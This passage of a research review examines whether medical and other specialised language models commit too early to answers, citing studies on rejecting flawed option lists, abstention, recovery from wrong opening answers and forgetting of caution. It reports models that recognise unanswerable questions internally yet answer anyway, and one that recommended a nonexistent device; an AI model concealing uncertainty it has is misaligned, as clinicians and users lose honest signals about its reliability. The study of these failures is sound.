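Among the other models on MetaMedQA, missing-answer recall rose with overall accuracy. Griot excluded Yi 1.5 9B and Meerkat, whose recall was misleading because they chose "None of the above" so often, and found a correlation of 0.947 among the remaining ten. The fitted line has a slope of 1.319 (95% interval 1.136 to 1.502), so a model that is 10 points more accurate is expected to have recall about 13 points higher.

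The knowledge view predicts this correlation, but the correlation shows little about specialization. Of the two medical models, one is missing from the calculation and the other has a recall of zero. The ten models also differ in size and age, so the correlation doesn't show how more medical training would change a single model. In Kim and Jung's mathematics test, a similar correlation depended almost entirely on the weakest model.

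With only 115 items, MetaMedQA could also miss a fairly large effect. The 95% interval for GPT-4o's recall runs from about 37% to 55%. Two models with recall near 50% would have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be statistically significant, if their results are treated as independent samples. A 10-point loss of recall in a specialised model therefore could not be distinguished from chance.

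### Rejecting a list and recognising an unanswerable question

MetaMedQA also measures unknown-answer recall, the share of the 162 unanswerable questions on which a model chose "I don't know or cannot answer". Nine of the twelve models scored zero. GPT-4o scored 3.7%, and Meerkat scored 1.2%, or two questions.

Griot then gave GPT-4o several different instructions, and the two kinds of recall responded differently.

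| What the instructions told GPT-4o | Missing-answer recall | Unknown-answer recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 46.1% | 3.7% |
| Some questions may be too hard or impossible for it | 43.4% | 44.4% |
| Some questions are tricks, and the right answer may not be listed | 53.9% | 51.8% |
| How the researchers had built the test | 36.5% | 15.4% |

Warning GPT-4o that some questions might be impossible made it far better at recognising unanswerable questions, but no better at noticing when the right answer was missing from the options. Even when the instructions mentioned this possibility, the rise in its recall for such cases was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

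*Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reanalyses MetaMedQA, treating confidence, missing-answer recognition and unknown-answer recognition as separate abilities. It measures them in two OpenAI models, a small older one and a much stronger newer one.

| Measure | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
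| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Missing-answer recall | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unknown-answer recall | 25.9% | 56.2% |

The newer model did better on every measure and was well calibrated overall, with average confidence only about 6 points above its accuracy. But it failed to choose "None of the above" on about a third of the items where that was the right answer. Those items make up just 8% of the test, so these failures barely affect the averages.

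The smaller model did better on unanswerable questions than on questions with missing answers, whereas GPT-4o without extra instructions did much worse on the unanswerable ones. Part of this difference may arise because the models in the reanalysis were also asked whether they needed more information, which could have hinted that some questions had no answer.

Neither of the two models is specialised, so the reanalysis provides no direct evidence about specialisation. But it shows why a single abstention score for a medical model would be hard to interpret. Medical training could make a model more likely to answer "I don't know" but also worse at detecting that the right diagnosis isn't listed.

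### Medical models against unrelated general models

A larger and more recent test does find a medical model doing worse than general ones. In *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In one experiment, they took 2,382 questions from four medical datasets and replaced the right answer with "none of the above".

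| Model | Right answer, when listed | "None of the above", when right | "None of the above", on questions first answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 235B, medical | 72.1% | 51.1% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B, general | 82.3% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B, general | 78.6% | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, general | 78.9% | 69.0% | 73.7% |

Baichuan's score fell 21 points when the right answer was not among the options, compared with 10 to 16 points for the three general models. The last column matters most because, as in Kim and Jung's test, it removes most of the effect of missing knowledge. Baichuan still picked a wrong answer 45% of the time there, compared with 26% to 30% for the general models.

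However, none of the general models is Baichuan's base counterpart. They come from other developers, are much smaller and had different training throughout. Baichuan may also be poorly suited to the test format. When Du and colleagues split each question into a yes-or-no judgement for each option, 34% of Baichuan's answers changed, compared with 12% to 17% for the three general models. Reordering the options also changed more of Baichuan's answers than theirs. A model this sensitive to format might struggle with an unfamiliar "none of the above" option even without medical training.

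In another experiment, the researchers left the right answer in place and added an option to abstain. The three medical models abstained least of all 23 models: MedGemma 4B on 0.8% of questions, Baichuan on 1.7% and MedGemma 27B on 2.1%. Greater knowledge can't explain this, because MedGemma 27B got 36% of these questions wrong before it had the option to abstain, while Gemma 4 31B got 20% wrong and abstained twice as often as MedGemma 27B.

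That pattern is suggestive, but the differences are small. The general Qwen3.8 27B abstained on only 2.3% of questions, while one of the weakest general models, Qwen3.5 0.8B, abstained on 35%. Abstaining when a right answer is available is also a different skill from rejecting a list of options that are all wrong.

Another problem with comparing MedGemma to Gemma 4 is that Google built MedGemma from the older Gemma 3. According to Guo and colleagues, general Gemma 3 models of all four sizes chose "None of the Above" less often than random guessing would. MedGemma's low rate of choosing that option may therefore come from Gemma 3 rather than from medical specialisation.

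The models' confidence fits that explanation. Across all of Du and colleagues' tasks, the two MedGemma models gave a probability of at least 90% to more than four-fifths of their answers, but only 54% and 61% of those answers were right. The general Gemma 4 models did so for an even larger share of their answers, of which 62% and 66.5% were right. Extreme confidence therefore seems common in Gemma models, with or without medical training.

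Dorfner and colleagues' comparison within model families comes closer to isolating the effect of medical training than either of these experiments. Three of the four medical models described earlier were worse than their general-purpose counterparts at recognising missing information, though differences in general assistant training may explain part of this.

### Mathematics models before and after instruction training

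The largest before-and-after differences come from mathematics. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models simple addition problems with two wrong answers and no "none of the above" option. A typical problem was 59 + 63, with 117 and 123 as the options. They instructed the model to "respond solely with A or B". A model passed if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct sum.

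For a few models, the researchers could test versions from different stages of training. In the table, "pretrained" means a version not yet trained to follow instructions. The last column shows accuracy when one of the two options was right.

| Model and stage | Passed, no hint | Passed, told the answer might be missing | Passed, told to choose one anyway | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
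| Qwen2-Math-7B, pretrained | 99% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, after instruction training | 16% | 53% | 16% | 89% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, pretrained | 92% | 99% | 94.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after instruction tuning | 12% | 30% | 42.5% | 86% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, after reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general), pretrained | 41% | 49% | 34% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (general), after instruction training | 0% | 2% | 0% | 95% |
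| Qwen2.5-14B (general), pretrained | 80% | 91% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (general), after instruction training | 39% | 88% | 55% | 95% |

Without a hint, both mathematics models' pass rates fell by at least 80 points after instruction training. Addition is well within their specialty, and they still chose the right answer on 86% to 89% of ordinary questions. So being good at a subject was not enough to make them reject wrong answers in it.

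These results don't isolate the effect of specialisation, because both versions of each model were mathematics models. They show how instruction training affected models that were already specialised. The two general models had similar training and also got much worse, which suggests that specialising in mathematics had little to do with the decline. Qwen2.5-7B fell only 41 points, but that took it to zero.

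The pretrained versions suggest that learning more mathematics did no harm. Before instruction training, Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time, compared with 41% for the similarly sized general model, Qwen2.5-7B. However, Qwen2-Math comes from an earlier generation of models, so this isn't a comparison with its base counterpart either.

The pretrained models may also score high because they have had little practice at following instructions. Such a model may just write the total and ignore the demand for A or B. Góral and colleagues count that as a pass, although the model may never have considered whether the options were valid. In one of their examples, Qwen2-Math answered 59 + 63 and then went on to write and answer new arithmetic problems. But it had first written that 122 was not among the options, so it can't have ignored them altogether.

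Results on this test depend heavily on whether a model follows instructions. In one comparison without a hint, removing the instruction to answer only A or B raised the pass rate from 9% to 84%. A model that fails may be able to recognise that both options are wrong but follow the instruction anyway. That is still an error, and it could be dangerous in a clinic, but it isn't quite premature closure, because the model may never have accepted the answer as true.

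Small changes in wording also had odd effects. The instruction-tuned DeepSeekMath passed more often when told that it must choose one of the options (42.5%) than when given no hint (12%). The pretrained Qwen2-Math scored 98% on two-digit sums with the original wording of the basic instruction, but averaged 82% across six versions of it. The exact size of the gap between the stages therefore means little, though the gap is too large for wording alone to explain.

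DeepSeekMath recovered to 100% after reinforcement learning, so the loss need not be permanent. The model may have learned to question the options, or it may have learned to work out a sum and report the total whatever the prompt asks for. Either would earn a perfect score here, but only the first would help much on medical questions, where a model often can't calculate the answer independently of the options.

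The pattern was less regular outside arithmetic. On general knowledge questions, the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B did no better than its instruction-trained version. Góral and colleagues also used 200 medical questions and found that models were about as poor at rejecting every option as they were in arithmetic, but they tested no medical models. Machcha and colleagues report that instruction tuning did not consistently improve abstention on medical exam questions, a much milder result than the collapse in arithmetic.

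### Reasoning training

Training a model to reason is another form of specialization, though in a skill more than a field. Developers train a general model to write long step-by-step solutions, mostly to mathematics and science problems whose answers a program can check. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how this training affects abstention by giving 20 models questions from 20 datasets, including questions with unknown answers, false premises or too little information.

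Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, the fields in which developers explicitly train these models. This counts against the knowledge view, under which a model should get better at recognising unanswerable questions in a field it has just practised. The result fits better with an explanation based on the training signal, since problems with checkable answers give a model little practice at declining to answer.

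The figure is an average over very different kinds of question, so it doesn't show how models handle lists of wrong answers in particular. A model makes a related mistake when it answers a question with a false premise, but a list gives it specific answers to reject. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that larger models were hardly better at abstaining, whereas recall on MetaMedQA was generally higher in larger and newer models, so the two tests may measure partly different abilities.

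*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. If medical models are similar, a specialised model with a high false-action rate may still be able to detect a flawed list of options, but a test that records only the chosen letter wouldn't show this.

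### What the comparisons add up to

No published study seems to have compared a specialised model with its base model, differing only in the specialised training, on a large set of questions with and without a correct option. The closest attempt is MetaMedQA, which covers one base model, two medical models and 115 questions. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of legal, financial or programming models.

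MedGemma and Gemma 3 would be an obvious pair to test, because Google has released the weights of both in matching sizes. With 500 questions that have no valid option, the 95% interval for the difference in how often the two models reject every option would extend about 6 percentage points either way, and probably less if both models answered the same questions. The test would also need to use the instruction-trained version of each model, so that having ordinary assistant training in only one of them didn't affect the comparison.

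The evidence so far doesn't support a general claim that specialization makes models worse at rejecting every option. Some medical models reject or abstain less often than the general models they were compared with, and in Dorfner and colleagues' tests the gap was sometimes very large. But Meerkat did so more often, and the largest drops in rejection or abstention came from instruction training, in both general and specialised models. The table gives the main confound in each case.

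| Study | What the model was compared with | Direction and size | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griot, internistai 7B | Its base counterpart | No change, with recall at 0% for both | The base model could not score any lower |
| Griot, Meerkat 7B | Its base counterpart | Better, from 0% to the third-highest recall of twelve models | It rejected 21.5% of all lists, mostly wrongly |
| *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* | Nothing comparable, as both models are general | Recall of 19% and 68% | It includes no specialised model |
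| Dorfner and colleagues, four medical models | General chat models from the same families | Three worse by 29 to 54 points, one better by 10 | General assistant training also differed, and the task was to notice missing information |
| Du and colleagues, Baichuan-M3 | Different general models | Worse, at 51% against 66% to 69% | Size, developer and sensitivity to format |
| Du and colleagues, MedGemma | Newer general models (Gemma 4) | Fewer abstentions, at 1% to 2% against 4% to 5% | MedGemma comes from Gemma 3, and the right answer was available |
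| Góral and colleagues, Qwen2-Math-7B | The same model before instruction training | Worse, from 99% to 16% | The earlier version may pass by ignoring the instruction to choose |
| Góral and colleagues, DeepSeekMath-7B | The same model at three stages | Worse, from 92% to 12%, then 100% after reinforcement learning | As for Qwen2-Math, and both were already mathematics models |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Models without reasoning training | 24% less abstention on average | The training targets reasoning, and the questions are of many kinds |

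## Whether specialised models recover from a wrong first answer

One way to avoid premature closure is to reject a flawed list. Another is to give up a first answer that no longer fits. The doctors who mistook a brain tumour for vasculitis failed to do this for months.

A wrong first answer can come from someone else or from one's own thinking. If a man is having a heart attack and his doctor accepts a nurse's note that says "probably heartburn", she has yielded to a suggestion. If there is no note, but she thinks of heartburn because the pain began after dinner and then discounts an abnormal heart tracing, she has anchored on her own idea. Yielding can be reasonable because the nurse may know something the doctor doesn't, whereas the doctor's own first idea adds no evidence. The tests below differ in which of these errors they measure, and few compare a medical model with its base model.

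### Starting the model's reply with a wrong answer

Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, wrote the first sentence of each model's reply and let the model continue. The sentence tentatively proposed a wrong option, as in "I think the answer is B, but I am not sure". Because the sentence is in the model's own reply, the model isn't deferring to a nurse or a patient. But the researchers chose the option, and the model might never have considered it. The test measures whether a model can drop a wrong answer already in its reply, which is closer to anchoring than to yielding but isn't quite either.

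Thapa and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of a general model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the published training examples of three medical models, MedReason, HuatuoGPT-o1 and m1. The examples are medical questions with reasoning written by larger general models. Thapa and colleagues used the same procedure each time and left out questions known to appear in the tests. Llama had already been through ordinary assistant training, so this comparison avoids the main weakness of the one by Dorfner and colleagues.

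The table shows accuracy on 12,609 questions from 11 tests. The wrong-start figures are averages over three different opening sentences.

| Model | Normal start | Wrong start | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general | 44.4% | 29.3% | 15.1 |
| Llama trained on MedReason's examples | 50.4% | 24.4% | 26.0 |
| Llama trained on HuatuoGPT-o1's examples | 51.9% | 32.6% | 19.3 |
| Llama trained on m1's examples | 56.1% | 45.3% | 10.8 |
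| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, with reinforcement learning | 52.9% | 45.2% | 7.7 |
| QwQ-32B, general | 63.4% | 58.1% | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, general | 68.2% | 58.7% | 9.5 |
| GPT-4o, general | 68.2% | 63.7% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, general | 71.7% | 68.0% | 3.7 |
| o4-mini, general | 74.4% | 74.3% | 0.1 |

The MedReason version's accuracy fell by 26 points, more than half. But Llama lost 15 points without any medical training, so at most 11 points of the fall can be attributed to specialization.

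Even 11 points may overstate how much the MedReason training added to the loss. Llama scored 44.4% when answering immediately but 51.6% when told to reason step by step, and the paper's example of a wrong-start prompt also calls for step-by-step reasoning. If all the wrong-start prompts did, Llama's loss should be measured from 51.6%, which makes it about 22 points, and the MedReason training added only about 4 more.

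Comparing accuracy after the wrong start avoids this problem. The MedReason version did 5 points worse than plain Llama, the HuatuoGPT-o1 version 3 points better and the m1 version 16 points better. Medical fine-tuning harmed recovery in one case out of three. The researchers also trained another general model, Qwen2.5 7B, but give no wrong-start result for it before medical training.

The MedReason version was no more accurate than Llama reasoning step by step, so it didn't lose flexibility in exchange for more knowledge either. On questions that mainly require recalling a fact, its accuracy fell from 54.9% with a normal start to 28.1% with a wrong one, so knowing the fact did not ensure that it recovered.

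When the models answered incorrectly, they usually gave the wrong answer they had been started with. Thapa and colleagues report that MedReason did this 86% of the time and the m1 version 68%. These must be shares of their errors, because MedReason got 24% of all questions right. If a model's errors on four-option questions were spread evenly across the three wrong options, a third would match the answer it was started with.

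The difference between the versions may come from the reasoning they learned to imitate. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for MedReason and HuatuoGPT-o1, which averages 371 and 312 words per question, respectively. The reasoning for m1 averages 955 words and was written by DeepSeek-R1, which itself recovers well. A model trained on long solutions that include checks and corrections may learn to check and correct its own work. But the training sets also contain different questions, and the researchers didn't run the wrong-start test on versions trained without the reasoning.

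The opening sentence affected scores about as much as the training did. Llama scored 20.5% after "I think the answer is…" but 37.0% after "My initial hypothesis is…". The MedReason version scored 3 to 6 points lower than Llama after each of the three sentences. The HuatuoGPT-o1 version scored higher than Llama after two and slightly lower after the other. Each sentence also proposed a different wrong option, so the wording may not be the only cause of these differences.

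The larger general models recovered much better, but they differ from the small medical ones in too many ways for the comparison to show what specialization does. Size alone doesn't explain their results, since Qwen3-235B lost more than the much smaller QwQ-32B. o4-mini may have recovered almost perfectly partly because it reasons privately before it writes a reply, so an opening sentence may not disturb its reasoning in the same way.

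### The same questions with different training

Thapa and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with helping models recover. HuatuoGPT-o1 with reinforcement learning did far better after a wrong start than the version that had only been fine-tuned. But the scores for the reinforcement learning version are identical to those the paper lists for the developers' public release, so it may be that release. Thapa and colleagues trained the fine-tuned version themselves, so the two versions may differ in more than reinforcement learning.

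Another of their experiments is a better comparison. They selected 7,627 difficult medical questions that require reasoning and trained two models on them. They fine-tuned one on these questions, with worked reasoning, together with m1's examples. For the other, they took the m1 version and trained it further on the questions with reinforcement learning.

| Training | Normal start | Wrong start | Points lost |
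|---|---|---|---|
| m1's examples only | 56.1% | 45.3% | 10.8 |
| With the difficult questions, by fine-tuning | 56.8% | 41.5% | 15.3 |
| With the difficult questions, by reinforcement learning | 58.8% | 47.2% | 11.6 |

The additional fine-tuning barely changed normal accuracy but made recovery about 4 points worse. Fine-tuning on two other sets of equally difficult questions had almost exactly the same effect. Reinforcement learning raised both scores by similar amounts, so the model became more accurate in general but not specifically better at recovering. Thapa, Wu and colleagues reported in *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, that the kind of question also made little difference with reinforcement learning.

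Both models trained on the same questions, so medical content can't explain why one recovered better than the other. This supports the view that the training signal is responsible. Additional fine-tuning did less harm to Qwen2.5 7B, at most 2 points, so the harm may depend on the model.

### Practising recovery

The researchers then tried to teach recovery directly. In about a quarter of m1's examples, they inserted a sentence proposing a wrong answer before the worked reasoning, which still reached the right answer. They drew these sentences from a list of nearly 40, some of which attributed the wrong answer to a textbook, a podcast or a medical journal.

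They also built two finished models, BioMed-R1 8B from Llama and BioMed-R1 32B from Qwen2.5 32B. They trained both models on the recovery examples and used reinforcement learning on the difficult questions.

| Model | Normal start | Wrong start |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, m1's examples | 56.1% | 45.3% |
| Llama, with recovery examples | 56.6% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, m1's examples | 51.1% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with recovery examples | 52.6% | 49.9% |
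| BioMed-R1 8B | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| BioMed-R1 32B | 64.4% | 61.3% |

Recovery examples removed about three-quarters of the loss in both small models and did not reduce accuracy on normal questions. So a medical model can be specialised and still recover well from a wrong first answer, at least on this test.

The test was easy for these models, though. All three of its opening sentences were on the list the researchers used in training, and the proposed answer was always wrong, in both training and the test. A model could do well by learning that an answer introduced with doubt is never correct, without reconsidering the case.

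A model that had learned only to distrust its opening sentence would abandon a right answer as well as a wrong one. To rule this out, a tester would also need to start some replies with the right answer. These replies would serve the same purpose as intact items in a test of rejecting all options. Thapa and colleagues report no such test, so it remains unclear whether BioMed-R1 revises its answers for good reasons.

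### Suggestions placed in the question

BiasMedQA, a test that Schmidgall and colleagues published in 2024, comes closer to measuring whether models yield to suggestions. They added a sentence favouring a wrong answer to 1,273 questions from the United States medical licensing exams. The sentences imitated seven biases, including self-diagnosis (the patient suggests a diagnosis), recency (a recent patient had similar symptoms) and false consensus (colleagues agree on a diagnosis).

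Of the six models tested, the added sentences affected GPT-4 least. The two most affected were PMC-LLaMA 13B, which is medically trained, and Llama 2 70B, a general model. The researchers did not test PMC-LLaMA's base model, so PMC-LLaMA's poor result may come from its small size or age rather than its medical training. All six models are now several generations old.

BiasMedQA has the same gap as the wrong-start test, because the added sentence never favoured the right answer. A model would do very well on it by ignoring everything patients and colleagues believed, but in a clinic that would mean ignoring useful evidence.

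### Cases built so that the familiar answer is wrong

In the chess experiments, the players thought of the familiar checkmate without prompting. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) tried to set a similar trap for language models. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions, called mARC-QA, in which familiar details point to a wrong answer.

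In some questions, a single fact rules out the usual answer. For example, one patient takes a blood thinner, which often leads to a brain bleed in exam questions, but this patient has no brain. Other questions give a test result near the usual treatment threshold, but that threshold doesn't apply to the patient. In others, the right choice is to seek more information before acting, which is an option in 53 of the questions. At least two of three physicians had to agree that a new medical graduate could reasonably answer each question, so missing knowledge is a less likely cause of errors.

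Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and OpenAI's o1 at 48%. In one case, where a blood pressure reading from an amputated limb made no sense, o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist.

Kim and colleagues also asked each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by a few days, and found that the models often repeated the same wrong answer. This repetition is a sign of overconfidence, but it doesn't show whether a model considered other answers first.

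Of these tests, mARC-QA comes closest to measuring whether a model anchors on its own first idea. But it records only the final answer, so a tester can't tell whether the model started with the familiar diagnosis and stuck to it. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't formally validated the questions as a measure of this effect. They compared the results with those on ordinary exam questions, whereas the chess researchers used two versions of the same position, one with the familiar solution and one without.

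The models also struggled with different questions from the physicians. The physicians averaged 36% on the 20 questions that most of them got wrong, and 73% on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on those 20, about the same as its overall score, so different things apparently misled the model and the physicians.

In tests by Kim and colleagues, the specialised models Medalpaca and two versions of Meditron3 scored close to zero, despite moderate results on ordinary medical exams. A model would score zero if it always chose the familiar answer or if it never gave a usable one. The researchers attribute the low scores to "tangential reasoning patterns", which fits the second explanation better, so the scores are poor evidence of premature closure.

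A newer study, *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026), provides fairer comparisons. It ran 77 models, including several medical models and the general models they came from, on the same 100 questions. Random guessing scored 23%.

| General model | Score | Medical model built from it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 19.0% | MedGemma 4B | 35.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24.0% | MedGemma 27B | 36.0% |
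| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | 15.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta 8B | 21.3% |

Medical training was associated with higher scores in the Gemma family and lower scores in the Llama family. With only 100 questions, differences of about 12 points are at the edge of what chance could produce, so only the result for MedGemma 4B is reasonably clear.

Even the MedGemma advantage depends on the prompt. When told to reason step by step, MedGemma 27B fell to 20.0%, while Gemma 3 27B rose to 27.7%. The researchers removed the option letters and required the full text of an answer, and MedGemma may have had trouble with this format. With the step-by-step prompt, it scored only 5.6% on a set of five-option questions, well below random guessing. The low scores in the table may partly reflect the same problem.

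HuatuoGPT-o1 8B did worse than Llama here but recovered much better than Llama in the wrong-start test. Dropping a proposed answer and resisting a familiar one may be separate abilities, and training for one may not improve the other.

Merenda and colleagues also gave both Gemma models 100 difficult questions from MetaMedQA, the test with missing and unanswerable options. MedGemma 27B scored 28.7% and Gemma 3 27B scored 16.3%. The paper reports only overall accuracy, so these scores don't show which model was better at rejecting every option.

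The strongest general models have overtaken the physicians' average on mARC-QA, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 78% and OpenAI's o3 scoring 68%. The comparison is rough because only five physicians took the test and the two studies used different prompts. Still, the earlier models' poor results did not reflect a fixed limit of language models.

### Keeping several diagnoses open

Doctors try to avoid anchoring by keeping a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and revising it as results arrive. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (April 2026) tested 21 leading models on 29 written cases and collected 16,254 responses. The models were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis and choosing tests, and generally better at final diagnosis and managing care.

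According to TechTarget's news report *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, the models in the study gave the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but failed more than 80% of the time to give an appropriate differential diagnosis. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) quotes the study's explanation that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers".

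The 80% figure needs careful interpretation because, as Peter Attia MD points out, the measure gives no partial credit. Suppose a model has to judge whether each of ten conditions belongs on the list, and judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only about 20% of the time, so it fails about 80% of the time. Such a model typically makes one or two mistakes per list, which is very different from settling on a single diagnosis. It might even include too many conditions.

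A weak differential is still a concern, since a doctor can't test for a disease that nobody has listed. But a model that writes a poor list hasn't necessarily committed to anything on it. The study also used off-the-shelf models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It didn't compare medical models with their base counterparts, so it can't show whether specialization makes differentials narrower.

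A more direct test would be to repeat Bass and colleagues' experiment on kidney specialists with MedGemma and Gemma 3. Each model would commit to a diagnosis from a short description before seeing the rest of the case, so any diagnosis it revised would be its own. The later information should contradict the first diagnosis in some cases and support it in others, to distinguish a model that responds to evidence from one that changes its answer whenever someone asks again.

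## What fine-tuning changes that could cause early commitment

Medical fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse at rejecting or revising an answer and sometimes made it better. Where it made the model worse, the model might have learned to assume that a right answer is always available, lost caution it had learned earlier, come to treat too much of its field as familiar, or learned that only answers earn rewards. Each of these changes would raise the false-action rate, so that rate alone isn't enough to distinguish them. But they should cause different problems elsewhere and need different fixes.

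### A shifted expectation

A model fine-tuned on exam questions that always list the right answer is never trained to reject all the options. It may also learn that "none of these" is almost never correct.

The rule that showed how referral affects a cardiologist's diagnoses also shows what this could do. Let the prior be the expected share of flawed lists before the model considers the question. Suppose the details of a question are nine times as likely if no listed answer is right as if one is. With a prior of 10%, the odds of a flawed list start at 1 to 9, and multiplying by 9 makes them even. With a prior of 1%, they start at 1 to 99 and reach only 1 to 11.

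| Prior share of flawed lists | Probability of "none" after 9-to-1 evidence | Evidence needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 9 to 1 |
| 1% | 8% | 99 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 999 to 1 |

The evidence and the model's skill at interpreting it are the same in every row. The low prior that a list is flawed is correct for exams, but it causes errors when the model is used where lists are flawed more often, such as in a clinic, where the first few diagnoses a doctor considers may all be wrong.

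The best demonstration of such a shift comes from image classifiers. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned classifiers on only some of the object categories the models already recognised. In one example, accuracy on the other categories fell from about 23% to 3%.

After fine-tuning, the classifiers could still distinguish the categories missing from the fine-tuning data from one another, and their internal features separated those categories better than before. But the classifiers had become very unlikely to predict any of them. When Mai and colleagues added the same constant to the score of every missing category, accuracy on those categories recovered.

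Adding a constant to a score multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so this repair amounts to restoring the old prior. In the example above, raising the probability of "none" from 1% back to 10% multiplies its odds by 11, which would require adding about 2.4 (the natural logarithm of 11) to its score.

The analogy with language models is imperfect, because "none of the above" isn't a kind of object with features of its own. Training with Adam, a common algorithm, also damaged the classifiers more, unless the researchers chose its settings carefully. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a similar algorithm.

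If the cause is a shifted expectation that one of the options is correct, the effect should appear in every subject. A model fine-tuned on medical exams should also become less likely to reject lists of legal options that contain no correct answer, but it should admit ignorance as readily as before when a question has no options. The odds it gives to "none" should fall by about the same factor on every question. Lists without a correct answer would therefore still get a higher probability of "none" than lists with one, and lowering the threshold for rejecting a list would recover much of the loss.

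Kim and Jung found that models rejected more lists when told that the answer might be missing. This fits this account, since the warning raises the model's prior that the answer is missing. But the warning could also help a model that had already noticed the problem and picked an option only to follow the usual exam format.

### Forgetting

Neural networks often lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers had described it by 1989, and *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) calls it particularly severe in large language models.

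Fine-tuning on exam questions could remove a model's caution. During assistant training, developers often teach a model to express uncertainty when it doesn't have the answer. Fine-tuning then changes any weights that help it pick the approved answers. If some of those weights also support caution, the model can become less cautious without being penalised for it.

Changing fewer weights might therefore preserve more of what the model learned earlier. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, the correction is typically the product of a 4,096 by 16 table and a 16 by 4,096 table, so the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

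In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), models fine-tuned with LoRA kept more of their earlier knowledge than models given ordinary fine-tuning, but improved less at the new task. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) cites later work in which LoRA did not always reduce forgetting more than ordinary fine-tuning. These results concern knowledge and skills, so they provide little evidence about caution.

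In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and separately on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They then gave the models five tests that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, including some with false premises or about concepts that don't exist. Fine-tuning made the models less likely to respond that they didn't know, even when the fine-tuning used LoRA.

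The paper argues that the models could still recognise unanswerable questions but had stopped saying so. Part of the evidence comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the original model's internal activity, which could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the fine-tuned model. But the probe may be picking up on the wording of a false premise, so its success doesn't prove that the model uses the same information to judge what it knows.

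The paper's other main evidence is that 60 training steps on "I don't know" examples restored much of the lost honesty. This is less impressive given its detailed results on false-premise questions, where full retraining on "I don't know" examples made the model refuse much more often but no better at choosing when to refuse. The HotpotQA version refused unanswerable questions 23 points more often than answerable ones, and after full retraining the gap was 21 points. If the test contains equal numbers of both kinds, the scores imply that refusals rose from about 50% to 86% on unanswerable questions and from about 26% to 65% on answerable ones.

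A different repair supports the researchers' argument better. They returned about a fifth of the medical version's weights to their original values, with a small adjustment. The average gap across the five tests widened from 35 to 46 points, while exam accuracy stayed the same. So the fine-tuning had suppressed an ability that the model could recover without losing what it had learned. But restoring randomly chosen weights with the same adjustment widened the gap to 40 points, so about half of the benefit didn't depend on choosing the weights that matter for honesty.

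The study also allows a rough comparison of medical and general training, because both versions came from the same model. The average gap was 35 points after medical fine-tuning and 31 after general-knowledge fine-tuning. Medical training did no more harm than general training, though the two question sets also differ in form and difficulty.

Forgetting should reduce caution in every subject and format, and reduce it more when training is longer or the weights change more. A handful of new examples shouldn't restore caution that the model has lost, but they might if fine-tuning has only suppressed it, as Shi, Wang and colleagues believe.

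### False familiarity

A model may also answer too readily because it recognises a name, even when it lacks the information needed to answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

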